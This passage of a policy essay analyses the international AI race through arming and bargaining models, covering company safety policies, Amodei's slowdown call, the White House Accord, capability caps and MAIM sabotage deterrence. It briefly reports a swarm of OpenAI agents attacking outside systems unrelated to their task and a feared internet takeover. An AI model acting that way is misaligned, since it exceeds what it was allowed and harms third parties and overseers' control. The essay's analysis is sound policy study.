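A deposit that the leader forfeits only if it breaks its promise works better. If domination is worth an extra 80, a deposit of more than 80 removes the temptation to break the promise. But a country with powerful AI might become so rich that losing the deposit wouldn't matter, or so strong that it could take the deposit back. Patell and Guest suggested keeping AI chips in a country that the leader doesn't control. The leader could use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the leader broke its word. They also discussed weapons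 that can fire only in response to an attack. They considered both ideas speculative and far outside normal national security policy.

The United States could take weaker steps now. It could give Congress more say over first strikes and covert action, reduce the secrecy around weapons designed with AI, and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules AI models are supposed to follow. A later president might reverse these steps, and anyone with full access to a model can cheaply retrain it to ignore its rules. Rivals would also need to know that the United States had no secret models, which might require the same chip tracking as a pause.

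Even weak steps might be enough if a rival is unsure how much danger it faces. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if it were crushed and 30 if it started a war to prevent that. It will attack if it puts the chance of being crushed above 30 percent. If it sees a 50 percent chance that AI can give one country the power to crush its rivals, an 80 percent chance that the United States would get there first, and an 80 percent chance that it would use the power, the overall risk is 32 percent. Lowering the last figure to 70 percent would lower the risk to 28 percent, and the rival would not attack. If the rival were certain of the first two points, it would hold off only if it put the chance of the United States using its power below 30 percent.

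## Promises of restraint by AI companies and governments

Most promises of restraint in AI are not checked by inspectors. Companies have published safety policies, signed an accord at the White House and called for slower development, usually on the condition that their rivals do the same. How much such a promise restrains a company depends on who decides whether rivals have met the condition and on what the company would lose by breaking the promise.

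### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The leading developers publish policies that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards a model with those abilities needs. In the April 2025 version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

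Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A later version let it lower those safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. According to *Time*, Anthropic still committed to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe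 was significant.

A promise to pause only if clearly ahead makes some sense, because a leader risks less by waiting. But in models where rivals cut safety to move faster, the danger is greatest when the race is close. In a close race, every company can honestly believe that it isn't clearly ahead, so all of them could keep going without breaking a promise.

A company that broke one of these policies would face only small legal penalties. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. By comparison, OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion or more in September (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The law also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so it deters a developer from quietly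 ignoring its policy more than from openly weakening it. Beyond the fines, the company would mainly risk its reputation with staff, customers and legislators.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development. First, since roughly that summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

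He proposed three steps, each with a different condition:

- Every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This needed the other companies, and for some measures the government's support.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, if they could verify compliance.

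Only the first of these was a promise by Anthropic alone, and it would not by itself slow anyone down. Amodei saw it as the step that would make it possible to check later promises. He also ruled out a halt to training. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would be enough to greatly reduce the risk.

Altman and Musk both responded favorably to the call for a slowdown, and *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described it as gaining traction. But Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the companies saw themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none would slow down without some assurance that the others would not take advantage. The companies also faced pressure from investors. AI stocks fell that week, while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above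 a trillion dollars. Altman postponed OpenAI's offering on safety grounds, which is some evidence that he meant what he said, though OpenAI kept seeking private investment.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning. A company in the lead has an interest in slowing everyone down, so its rivals have reason to discount its warnings even if they are sincere.

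A blog post from the research project AI Impacts questioned whether mutual restraint is as difficult as the companies' leaders suggest. Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, are among those who describe themselves as trapped in the race. The post asked whether these four, if they met and decided to pause together, would really fail to win over the other people they needed or to work out how to police the deal. This is a fair challenge to the view that the race is beyond anyone's control, since the four executives have far more influence over the outcome than isolated players in a laboratory game. But they would still face investors, a Chinese government that had promised nothing, and American competition law.

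### When keeping the promise may be illegal

Courts usually help people make binding promises by enforcing contracts. But if competitors agree to hold back a product, courts may block the agreement, because antitrust law treats many such agreements as harmful to customers.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. The subscribers argued that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety. Altman had replied that safety work did not have to wait for one.

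Even an unsuccessful antitrust suit makes coordination harder. Companies that want to reassure each other would do best to discuss exact limits, dates and ways of checking, but a plaintiff would cite those details as evidence of a conspiracy. Vague public statements are legally safer but give a rival much less to rely on. A formal antitrust exemption would probably be hard to get. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed one, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

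The lawsuit also shows that American companies, unlike states under anarchy, are subject to a higher authority. Congress could require all of them to slow down at once, which would remove both the antitrust risk and each company's fear that its domestic rivals would cheat.

### The White House Accord

The American government chose voluntary promises instead. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump's administration prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out its four layers of control:

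- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into outside systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

A signatory could keep every promise in these layers and still race, because nothing in them limits how fast a company may develop AI or how capable its models may become. The companies also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Unlike the clauses in the safety policies, the commitment applies whether or not rivals act, perhaps because it requires so little of the companies.

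Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the accord as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objected that the accord leaves the companies free to decide how much oversight they should have.

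The commitments have since become more specific. The White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On December 3 it met the six signatories (also covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), and they agreed on dates. 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, lists three tasks due at the end of December: forming internal safety teams, hiring outside auditors, and publishing a roadmap of technical controls for areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the companies set a January date for board reviews.

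Deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice, because anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year, but they do not add a penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the accord as nonbinding. A company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment, the president's displeasure and perhaps a stricter law later. The prospect of a stricter law could deter companies, but only if they expect Congress to act.

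### A limit on capability

Two months after the accord, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to arms control. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026), developers would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and no developer would pass a limit without showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

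A limit needs a unit of measurement, such as the tons used in the naval treaties. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A cap on it would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. That can make a model much better at a task without improving its ability to predict text. Limits on battleships between the wars similarly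 led navies to put more effort into cruisers.

The choice of measure also affects who gains from a deal. A developer that relies heavily on text prediction would have to slow down sooner under a perplexity cap than one that gets more from reinforcement learning. Each therefore has a reason to prefer a measure that leaves it room to grow, whether or not that measure best tracks the danger. Kaplan's objections look sound on their merits, and publishing figures that a competitor can use suggests some good faith. But the two companies have not yet agreed on what to limit, although both say they want a limit.

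### Why a lasting deal is slow to settle

Disputes over terms can delay an agreement even when both sides could enforce it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modeled such disputes as a contest of endurance. Two states each prefer either of two deals to no deal, but they disagree about which deal is better. Both hold out, though delay hurts them both, hoping that the other will give in. Once one does, a trigger strategy enforces the deal.

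Suppose each state gets 1 per year from the deal it prefers and 0 from the other, and loses 5 per year until they agree. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year (a δ of about 0.9), getting its preferred deal permanently is worth 10 today. A state that loses 5 per year by holding out therefore breaks even if the other side concedes at an average rate of once every two years. If both sides concede at that rate, the average wait is one year, and they have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year.

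If the discount rate is 5 percent instead, the better deal is worth 20. Each side is willing to hold out for longer, and the average wait rises to two years. In this simple case the expected wait is

1 / (*ρ*(*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>)),

where *ρ* is the discount rate and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are what each side loses per year without a deal. Patience, which makes a deal easier to enforce, can therefore make it slower to reach.

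Like patience, a long agreement gives states a reason to hold out for better terms. Fearon found that states settle sooner if the benefits of cooperation will end at a fixed time, because better terms are then worth less. The table applies this to his example with the 10 percent discount rate.

| When the benefits of a deal end | Value of the better terms at the start | Chance of agreement within a year |
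|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | 2.6 | 99% |
| After 5 years | 3.9 | 94% |
| After 10 years | 6.3 | 80% |
| Never | 10 | 63% |

A three-year pause should be much easier to negotiate than a permanent division of AI power, provided the parties believe the pause will not settle the race for good. If they expect whoever leads when the pause ends to stay ahead forever, they will bargain over it as if it were permanent.

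These figures are for the model's slowest equilibrium, and Fearon expected long standoffs only in some cases. In his model, for example, the two states can't compromise between their preferred terms. In models where states can make any offer and know each other's position, they usually agree at once. Delay can return if each is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because a state can then hold out to show that it can manage without one.

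Fearon cited several studies in which negotiators argued more about who should give way than about cheating, but he warned that this evidence is biased. Governments rarely bargain seriously over a deal they think nobody could enforce, so cases where cheating is the main obstacle may never be negotiated. He expected those governments to discuss how to monitor a deal, sign vague agreements for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. The 2026 record includes much discussion of monitoring and many vague agreements. But one would also expect a vague accord from a president who opposes new AI rules, so it doesn't show that the signatories thought a stricter deal was unenforceable.

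### China and second place

The United States and China have an obvious dispute over whether a pause should freeze both countries where they stand, which would preserve the American lead, or begin only after China has caught up. Plan A leans toward China's side because it lets other countries catch up.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They recommend that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual deal.

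Chinese commentators read the September calls similarly. Qi (2026) interviewed several of them for *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, thought American companies wanted to stop their competitors from closing the gap. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a cover for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. A country that expects to catch up soon has a lot to lose from a freeze, and the article cites an estimate that the best American models were only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese ones.

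American officials gave these critics some support. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Amodei himself wanted tighter controls on chip exports alongside the slowdown.

A state newspaper chooses which experts to quote, and public complaints about American motives may be part of the bargaining, so these complaints do not prove that China would refuse a deal on better terms. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government-affiliated institute, called for coordination among major economies in the same article. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, criticized "fear-mongering" and confrontation but also spoke in favor of sound global governance.

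China might reject second place simply because it hopes for a bigger share of the benefits, which is a bargaining problem that better terms could solve. But China might also fear that the United States would use a lasting lead to coerce it. Fearon classed this kind of fear as a commitment problem. A larger share today would help only if it also made China safer later.

The bargaining model gives some support to Salib's recommendation. Suppose each country loses only 1 per year without a deal, so that the choice of terms matters as much as having a deal. The expected wait for a deal is then five years. If throttling raised China's loss to 3 per year, the wait would fall to two and a half years. But a threat works only if China believes agreeing would remove it. Export controls that stay in place whatever China does, as Amodei proposed, give it less reason to agree. China could also respond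 to throttling by building more of its own chips, which would reduce its loss from having no deal.

Unequal deals are also harder to enforce. Suppose the states share benefits worth 1 per year under a deal, a year of successful cheating is worth 2, and a year without a deal is worth -0.5. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a state that gets half the benefits will keep the deal if its rival would detect cheating and respond within about five years, but a state that gets a tenth will keep it only if the response would come within 2.7 years. A deal that kept China in second place would therefore need faster detection than an equal one, and monitoring costs already limit how long a pause can last.

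When Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments agreed on much less than a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, praised the White House for establishing a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraging further cooperation. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either may build. In November, Amodei was still urging the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety.

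### Whether conditional promises are a sensible first step

A company that promises to slow down only if others do may simply be refusing to be exploited. In Gan's game, a country does worst by pausing alone, and a conditional promise avoids that outcome while keeping a shared pause possible. If the danger is high enough to make the race an assurance game, such promises could be enough, provided each side can check on the other.

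If A promises to slow down only after B does, and B promises the same, both will race while keeping their promises because neither has to move first. OpenAI's 2025 clause has a further weakness in that it lets the company relax its safeguards when a rival is careless but doesn't require stronger ones when a rival is careful. If several companies had such clauses, a single lapse could lower standards across the industry.

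Small unconditional steps can break the deadlock. Anthropic announced in October that it had given staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access similar to that of its own employees. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. Amodei calls this pattern a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices. If so, restraint can help a company recruit staff even as it loses customers, and the contest models leave out this recruiting benefit.

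OpenAI may have had other reasons to admit assessors, since the accord also called for outside evaluation and OpenAI's models had caused the summer's worst incident. Assessors slow a company only slightly, so a rival that copies this step might not copy a six-month delay, which would set it back far more. Amodei also noted that a company has more influence over the others when it is ahead, but that its lead speeds up the whole field.

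In November he went beyond promises and proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, along with "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement and a wider policy of pacing. He still thought a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, though Anthropic would make that judgment itself too.

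A law of this kind would bind American companies even if China did not act. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that it would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. In Gan's model, this effect could be large at first but would weaken as China caught up, so the United States would have only a limited time in which it could slow down alone without losing much of its lead.

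## Whether the AI race is closer to arming or to the road to war

AI developers and their governments have so far competed mainly by spending. There is no public evidence that any government has attacked a rival's AI program to stop it. That record fits the arming models, but it would also fit a bargaining failure that has not happened yet, since a state has no reason to fight over a power shift until it expects one.

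| | Arming | Bargaining failure |
|---|---|---|
| Option to attack | Absent, or too costly to use | Available, and sometimes better than waiting |
| Power shift | Gradual enough for a rival to answer | Large and too fast to answer |
| A lead | Fades as others catch up | Lasts, and lets the winner dictate terms |
| Who decides | Companies and governments, each for itself | Governments, which control the armed forces |
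| What is lost | Money and precaution, every year | Whatever the attack destroys, up to a nuclear war |

### Why the race looks like arming

Companies cannot make war on each other, and the worst that normally happens to one that falls behind is bankruptcy.

Governments have answered their rivals in AI mainly with money and trade rules rather than military force. Abraham and colleagues noted that successive American administrations have relied on industrial policy, export controls and investment restrictions, and that China and the European Union have launched similar programs. In January 2026 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy for military AI. It held that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. These measures all count as arming in Coe's broad sense, which included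 the sanctions on Iraq.

A lead in AI may also be hard to turn into power over other countries. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the former White House official Jacob Stokes for the think tank CNAS, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. Stokes argued that a country with AGI would gain no wealth or influence until it applied the technology to particular jobs and did them more cheaply than by other means. He also found that AGI matters less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley.

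Nuclear weapons further limit what a lead can achieve. Fearon argued in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI would give no country a reliable way to destroy a rival's whole arsenal or block every missile. Nobody could rehearse such an attack, and the defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect their controls from outside networks. If an attack disabled 95 percent of 600 warheads, 30 would remain. So even a country with an enormous economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear rival. In the war constraint, the cost of war (*c*) stays very high however much AI raises the offensive advantage (*m*). Fearon worried more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

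His argument is about what AI can do, but as Karl Mueller pointed out in the same collection, leaders act on what they believe it can do. A government that wrongly thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail would have the same reason to attack as one that was right.

### A lead that rivals could not undo

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known argument that AI could lead to an attack. They expect great powers to see a rival's sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) as a threat to their survival. That rival could design new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence.

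The sudden shift in power would come from what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. A lead of a few months could then grow until nobody could close it. This is the commitment problem in Powell's model of shifting power. Patell and Guest added that even a sincere promise might not reassure rivals, who may suspect that a country close to dominance will start to want it.

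A critic writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, assumes the same winner-takes-all prize but concludes that each side will rush to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI before the other does, and that deterrence cannot stop them. The critic calls this preemption, but neither side attacks the other. The scenario is a race like Tan's, but a government that can sabotage its rival has a third choice besides losing and launching something dangerous.

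### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a system of deterrence based on that third choice. A state that saw a rival bidding for sole control would disable the rival's project, starting with spying and covert sabotage and moving up to cyberattacks and, if necessary, missiles. Expecting this, no state would make the bid.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War threat of nuclear retaliation, but the two work differently. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that nuclear deterrence punishes an attack after it happens, while MAIM stops a project before it succeeds. MAIM therefore doesn't need a force that can survive a first strike. The paper instead compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

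In the earlier example, a frightened rival would lose 100 if it were crushed and 30 in a war to prevent that. Suppose the rival can also sabotage the leader, losing 5 but halving its chance of being crushed.

| Chance of being crushed | Without sabotage | With sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Waits | Waits |
| 10% to 30% | Waits | Sabotages |
| 30% to 50% | Goes to war | Sabotages |
| Above 50% | Goes to war | Goes to war |

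Sabotage gives the rival an alternative to war in the third row, but it also tempts the rival to act in the second row, where it would otherwise have done nothing. If sabotage sometimes escalates, having the option makes war less likely in the third row and more likely in the second. Much of the dispute over MAIM is about which row describes the world. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence will frighten states into conflict anyway, which is the third row. Critics who stress the danger of premature attacks based on poor intelligence are describing something closer to the second.

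If the data centers were protected so that sabotage reduced the danger by only a tenth, sabotage would never be the best choice, and the rival would again go to war at 30 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advise against hardening AI projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the same reasoning to object to MAIM, arguing that if developers learned to resist hackers and saboteurs, deterrence would rest only on threats of missile attack and would be dangerously unstable.

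Another objection is that the threat of sabotage may not deter the leader. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, pointed out that a state loses its AI program whether it stops or is sabotaged, so it might as well try for dominance. Suppose dominance is worth 100 and an attempt subtracts 10, whether or not it succeeds. If the leader gets nothing by holding back, it should try unless its chance of being sabotaged is above 90 percent. If it would instead get a shared future worth 40, any chance above 50 percent is enough to deter it. The threat therefore works much better alongside an offer to share the future, but that again raises the question of whether either side would keep its word.

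Hendrycks and Khoja replied that threats are useful even against a state determined to go ahead. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose less alarming methods.

### What the threat depends on

MAIM works only if rivals can detect each other's progress. One critic, David Abecassis, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections put it at months to years. The researcher Oscar Delaney argued in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that progress could be too slow as well, in which case the leader would never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. The leader could also add computing power gradually, so that no single step gave a rival cause to intervene.

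Hendrycks and Khoja proposed fully autonomous AI research as a red line. But in Amodei's account of 2026, AI is already speeding up its own development while people still direct the work, and a foreign spy would have trouble telling mostly automated research from fully automated research. Hendrycks and Khoja responded to the general problem by arguing that vague lines can deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without defining one, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because everyone can at least see a blackout.

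The second condition is vulnerable sites. Large data centers are hard to hide underground because they use so much power and give off so much heat, and in 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja considered security at most AI companies remarkably lax. Data centers have since been hit in war. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in early March 2026. Drones also hit an Amazon site in Bahrain. OODA Loop's *Iran hits Amazon data centres in jolt to Gulf AI drive* describes such facilities as hard to defend against air attack. On March 11 a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a Tehran data center belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, according to Georgia Tech. At the end of the month Iranian state media threatened a list of American technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia.

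None of these strikes looks like an attempt to stop a rival's AI. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* interprets Iran's as a way to restore deterrence by hurting the American stock market and the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest. The Gulf states, unlike the United States, also have no nuclear weapons, so Iran's willingness to bomb a data center there is weak evidence of whether China would bomb one in Texas. A strike on one building also does not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

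Threats also have to be believable. Delaney noted that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, and that it has good reason to fear how the United States would respond to an attack on its own soil. A ladder of escalation might help, because a small cyberattack could warn of a larger one. But this is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who was responsible, because a victim of anonymous sabotage may be delayed but can't tell from the attack whose line it has crossed.

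Each attack also delays a rival only temporarily. Suppose an attack sets the rival back six months and carries a 5 percent risk of war. Holding the rival back for five years would take ten attacks, and the chance that at least one led to war would be about 40 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a stopgap until inspections begin, which would have to happen before the cumulative risk of war grew too high.

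### How likely is an attack?

Delaney broke the prediction behind MAIM into three steps and gave his own odds for each:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China delays American AI by at least six months. Its options run from hacking and cut cables through assassinations and missiles to a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would wreck electronics (60 percent).
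- If so, the United States backs down (60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. The same figures imply about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which could lead to a world war. Delaney published his reasons on both sides, which makes the estimate easier for readers to challenge. But he treated the steps as largely independent, even though he acknowledged that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight. Accounting for this dependence would lower the risk of war more than the chance of success.

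Researchers at RAND put the risk lower. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make a preventive attack tempting. According to coverage in the newsletter Import AI, the odds are highest if leaders expect AGI to give whoever gets it first a decisive, rapid and lasting advantage. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

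That reverses the usual picture, in which the laggard attacks. Powell's model of shifting power supports the reversal, because a stronger state will fight to prevent a smaller decline. With the numbers used earlier, a state with an even chance of winning fights if it expects that chance to drop by more than about 7 percentage points. For a state with an 80 percent chance, a drop of just over 3 points is enough, while a state with a 30 percent chance would need a drop of about 9. The rising side can offer at most the whole current prize, which is a smaller improvement for a state that could take most of it by force. A country with a temporary monopoly on AGI would also know that the technology worked, whereas a laggard would be attacking based on a forecast.

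RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about what AGI will do could make the pressure on leaders to act especially strong, or could discourage them from taking great risks over a danger they cannot measure.

### When keeping up becomes too expensive

The two models fit together if a lagging state can spend to keep up, accept falling behind, or fight. In the earlier example, A and B share a prize worth 1 every year, or 10 in present value, and fighting is worth 4 to each. If B keeps up, it gets half the prize minus the yearly cost of keeping up. If B falls behind, its chance of winning a war drops and A demands a larger share from then on. The table gives B's best choice and the value of that choice to B.

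| Yearly cost of keeping up | Falling behind costs B 3 points | Falling behind costs B 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the prize | Keeps up (4.5) | Keeps up (4.5) |
| 15% of the prize | Falls behind (4.3) | Fights (4.0) |

B fights only if keeping up costs more than 10 percent of the prize and B would lose more than about 7 points by falling behind. A large expected shift leads to more arming as long as B can afford to respond. If the race is expensive and second place is tolerable, a state gives up quietly. Costly peace belongs in the bottom right corner, since a state that stopped arming there would risk conquest.

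Cheaper forms of attack make war more tempting. If a cyberattack could achieve the same result as a war at half the cost, B would stop paying to keep up once doing so cost 5 percent of the prize, instead of 10. The example leaves out A's reaction and the possibility that a real government could change its mind each year.

On this view, export controls are part of arming, but they also make it harder for China to keep up, which moves it toward the bottom row. American leaders who say that the winner of the race will dominate the world encourage China to think it is in the right-hand column. But ideas spread, open-weight models are free to copy, and Delaney thought that China might expect to follow quickly, perhaps with stolen models, and so see no need to attack. He added that a shortage of chips could keep China behind even if it had the same models.

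Several rival proposals would in effect move states out of the dangerous corner. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would have the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advanced AI, whoever wins the race. Both aim to make second place easier to bear. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that cumulative dangers such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. A leader that feared its own AI would also have a face-saving reason to slow down.

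There is less agreement about speed. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argued that the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replied, in effect, that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. The bargaining models support each of them on a different problem. A shorter period of uncertainty leaves less time for miscalculation, but a faster power shift is harder to compensate for, even with better information.

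### Companies and states

The arming model fits a race between companies well, even if a lead turns out to be permanent. A company that expects to lose for good cannot use force against its rival, but it can spend more, take less care, look for a merger or ask the government to step in. A larger expected shift therefore makes the race more wasteful and more reckless, as in the investment races with a finish line, but not violent.

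The United States and China are currently arming against each other, but either could attack. Russia may be more worrying. Hendrycks and Khoja thought that a country with a weak AI program might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. Delaney agreed that Russia may have more reason for sabotage than China because it cannot compete. A country that cannot keep up, however much it spends, is always in the bottom row of the table above.

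The two rivalries also affect each other. American companies make most of the decisions about speed, but foreign governments may hold the United States responsible for them. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. The American military has since signed AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which gives those analysts no reason to change their view.

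A company has little reason to take this danger into account. Suppose releasing a model early earns a company $1 billion in profit and raises the chance of a war that would do $10 trillion in damage by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected damage is $10 billion, ten times the profit, and nearly all of it falls on other people. Most of the war models leave this out because they treat each state as a single decision-maker.

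Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to set standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that would make military systems recognizable without inspections that expose secrets. This could ease an arms race over military AI. It would do less about recursive self-improvement, because the research that rivals fear would look civilian until it succeeded.

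### Observations that would separate the models

The same event can mean different things under each model, and some of the most useful tests have not happened.

| Observation | If the race is arming | If it is heading for bargaining failure | Known by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader slows down | Rivals catch up and take a larger share | Rivals also drop threats and plans to attack | No leader has slowed enough to tell |
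| The leader pulls ahead | Rivals spend more | Rivals threaten or sabotage the leader | Rivals have spent; no known sabotage of this kind |
| Data center design | Owners build for cost and speed | Owners bury, scatter or defend the sites | The largest sites are still easy to track |
| Capability thresholds | Thresholds trigger safety rules | Governments link them to threats of attack | Companies have safety thresholds; no government has publicly made such a threat |

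Since the strikes in the Gulf, it has been more difficult to tell why a project is being hardened. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that a rival that hardened its projects while refusing to negotiate would confirm its belligerent intentions. But any company with a data center near a war zone now has an innocent reason to protect it, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. Air defenses around a site in the Emirates would therefore prove little, but a frontier training site built deep under an American mountain, at great expense and far from any fighting, would be better evidence of fear of sabotage.

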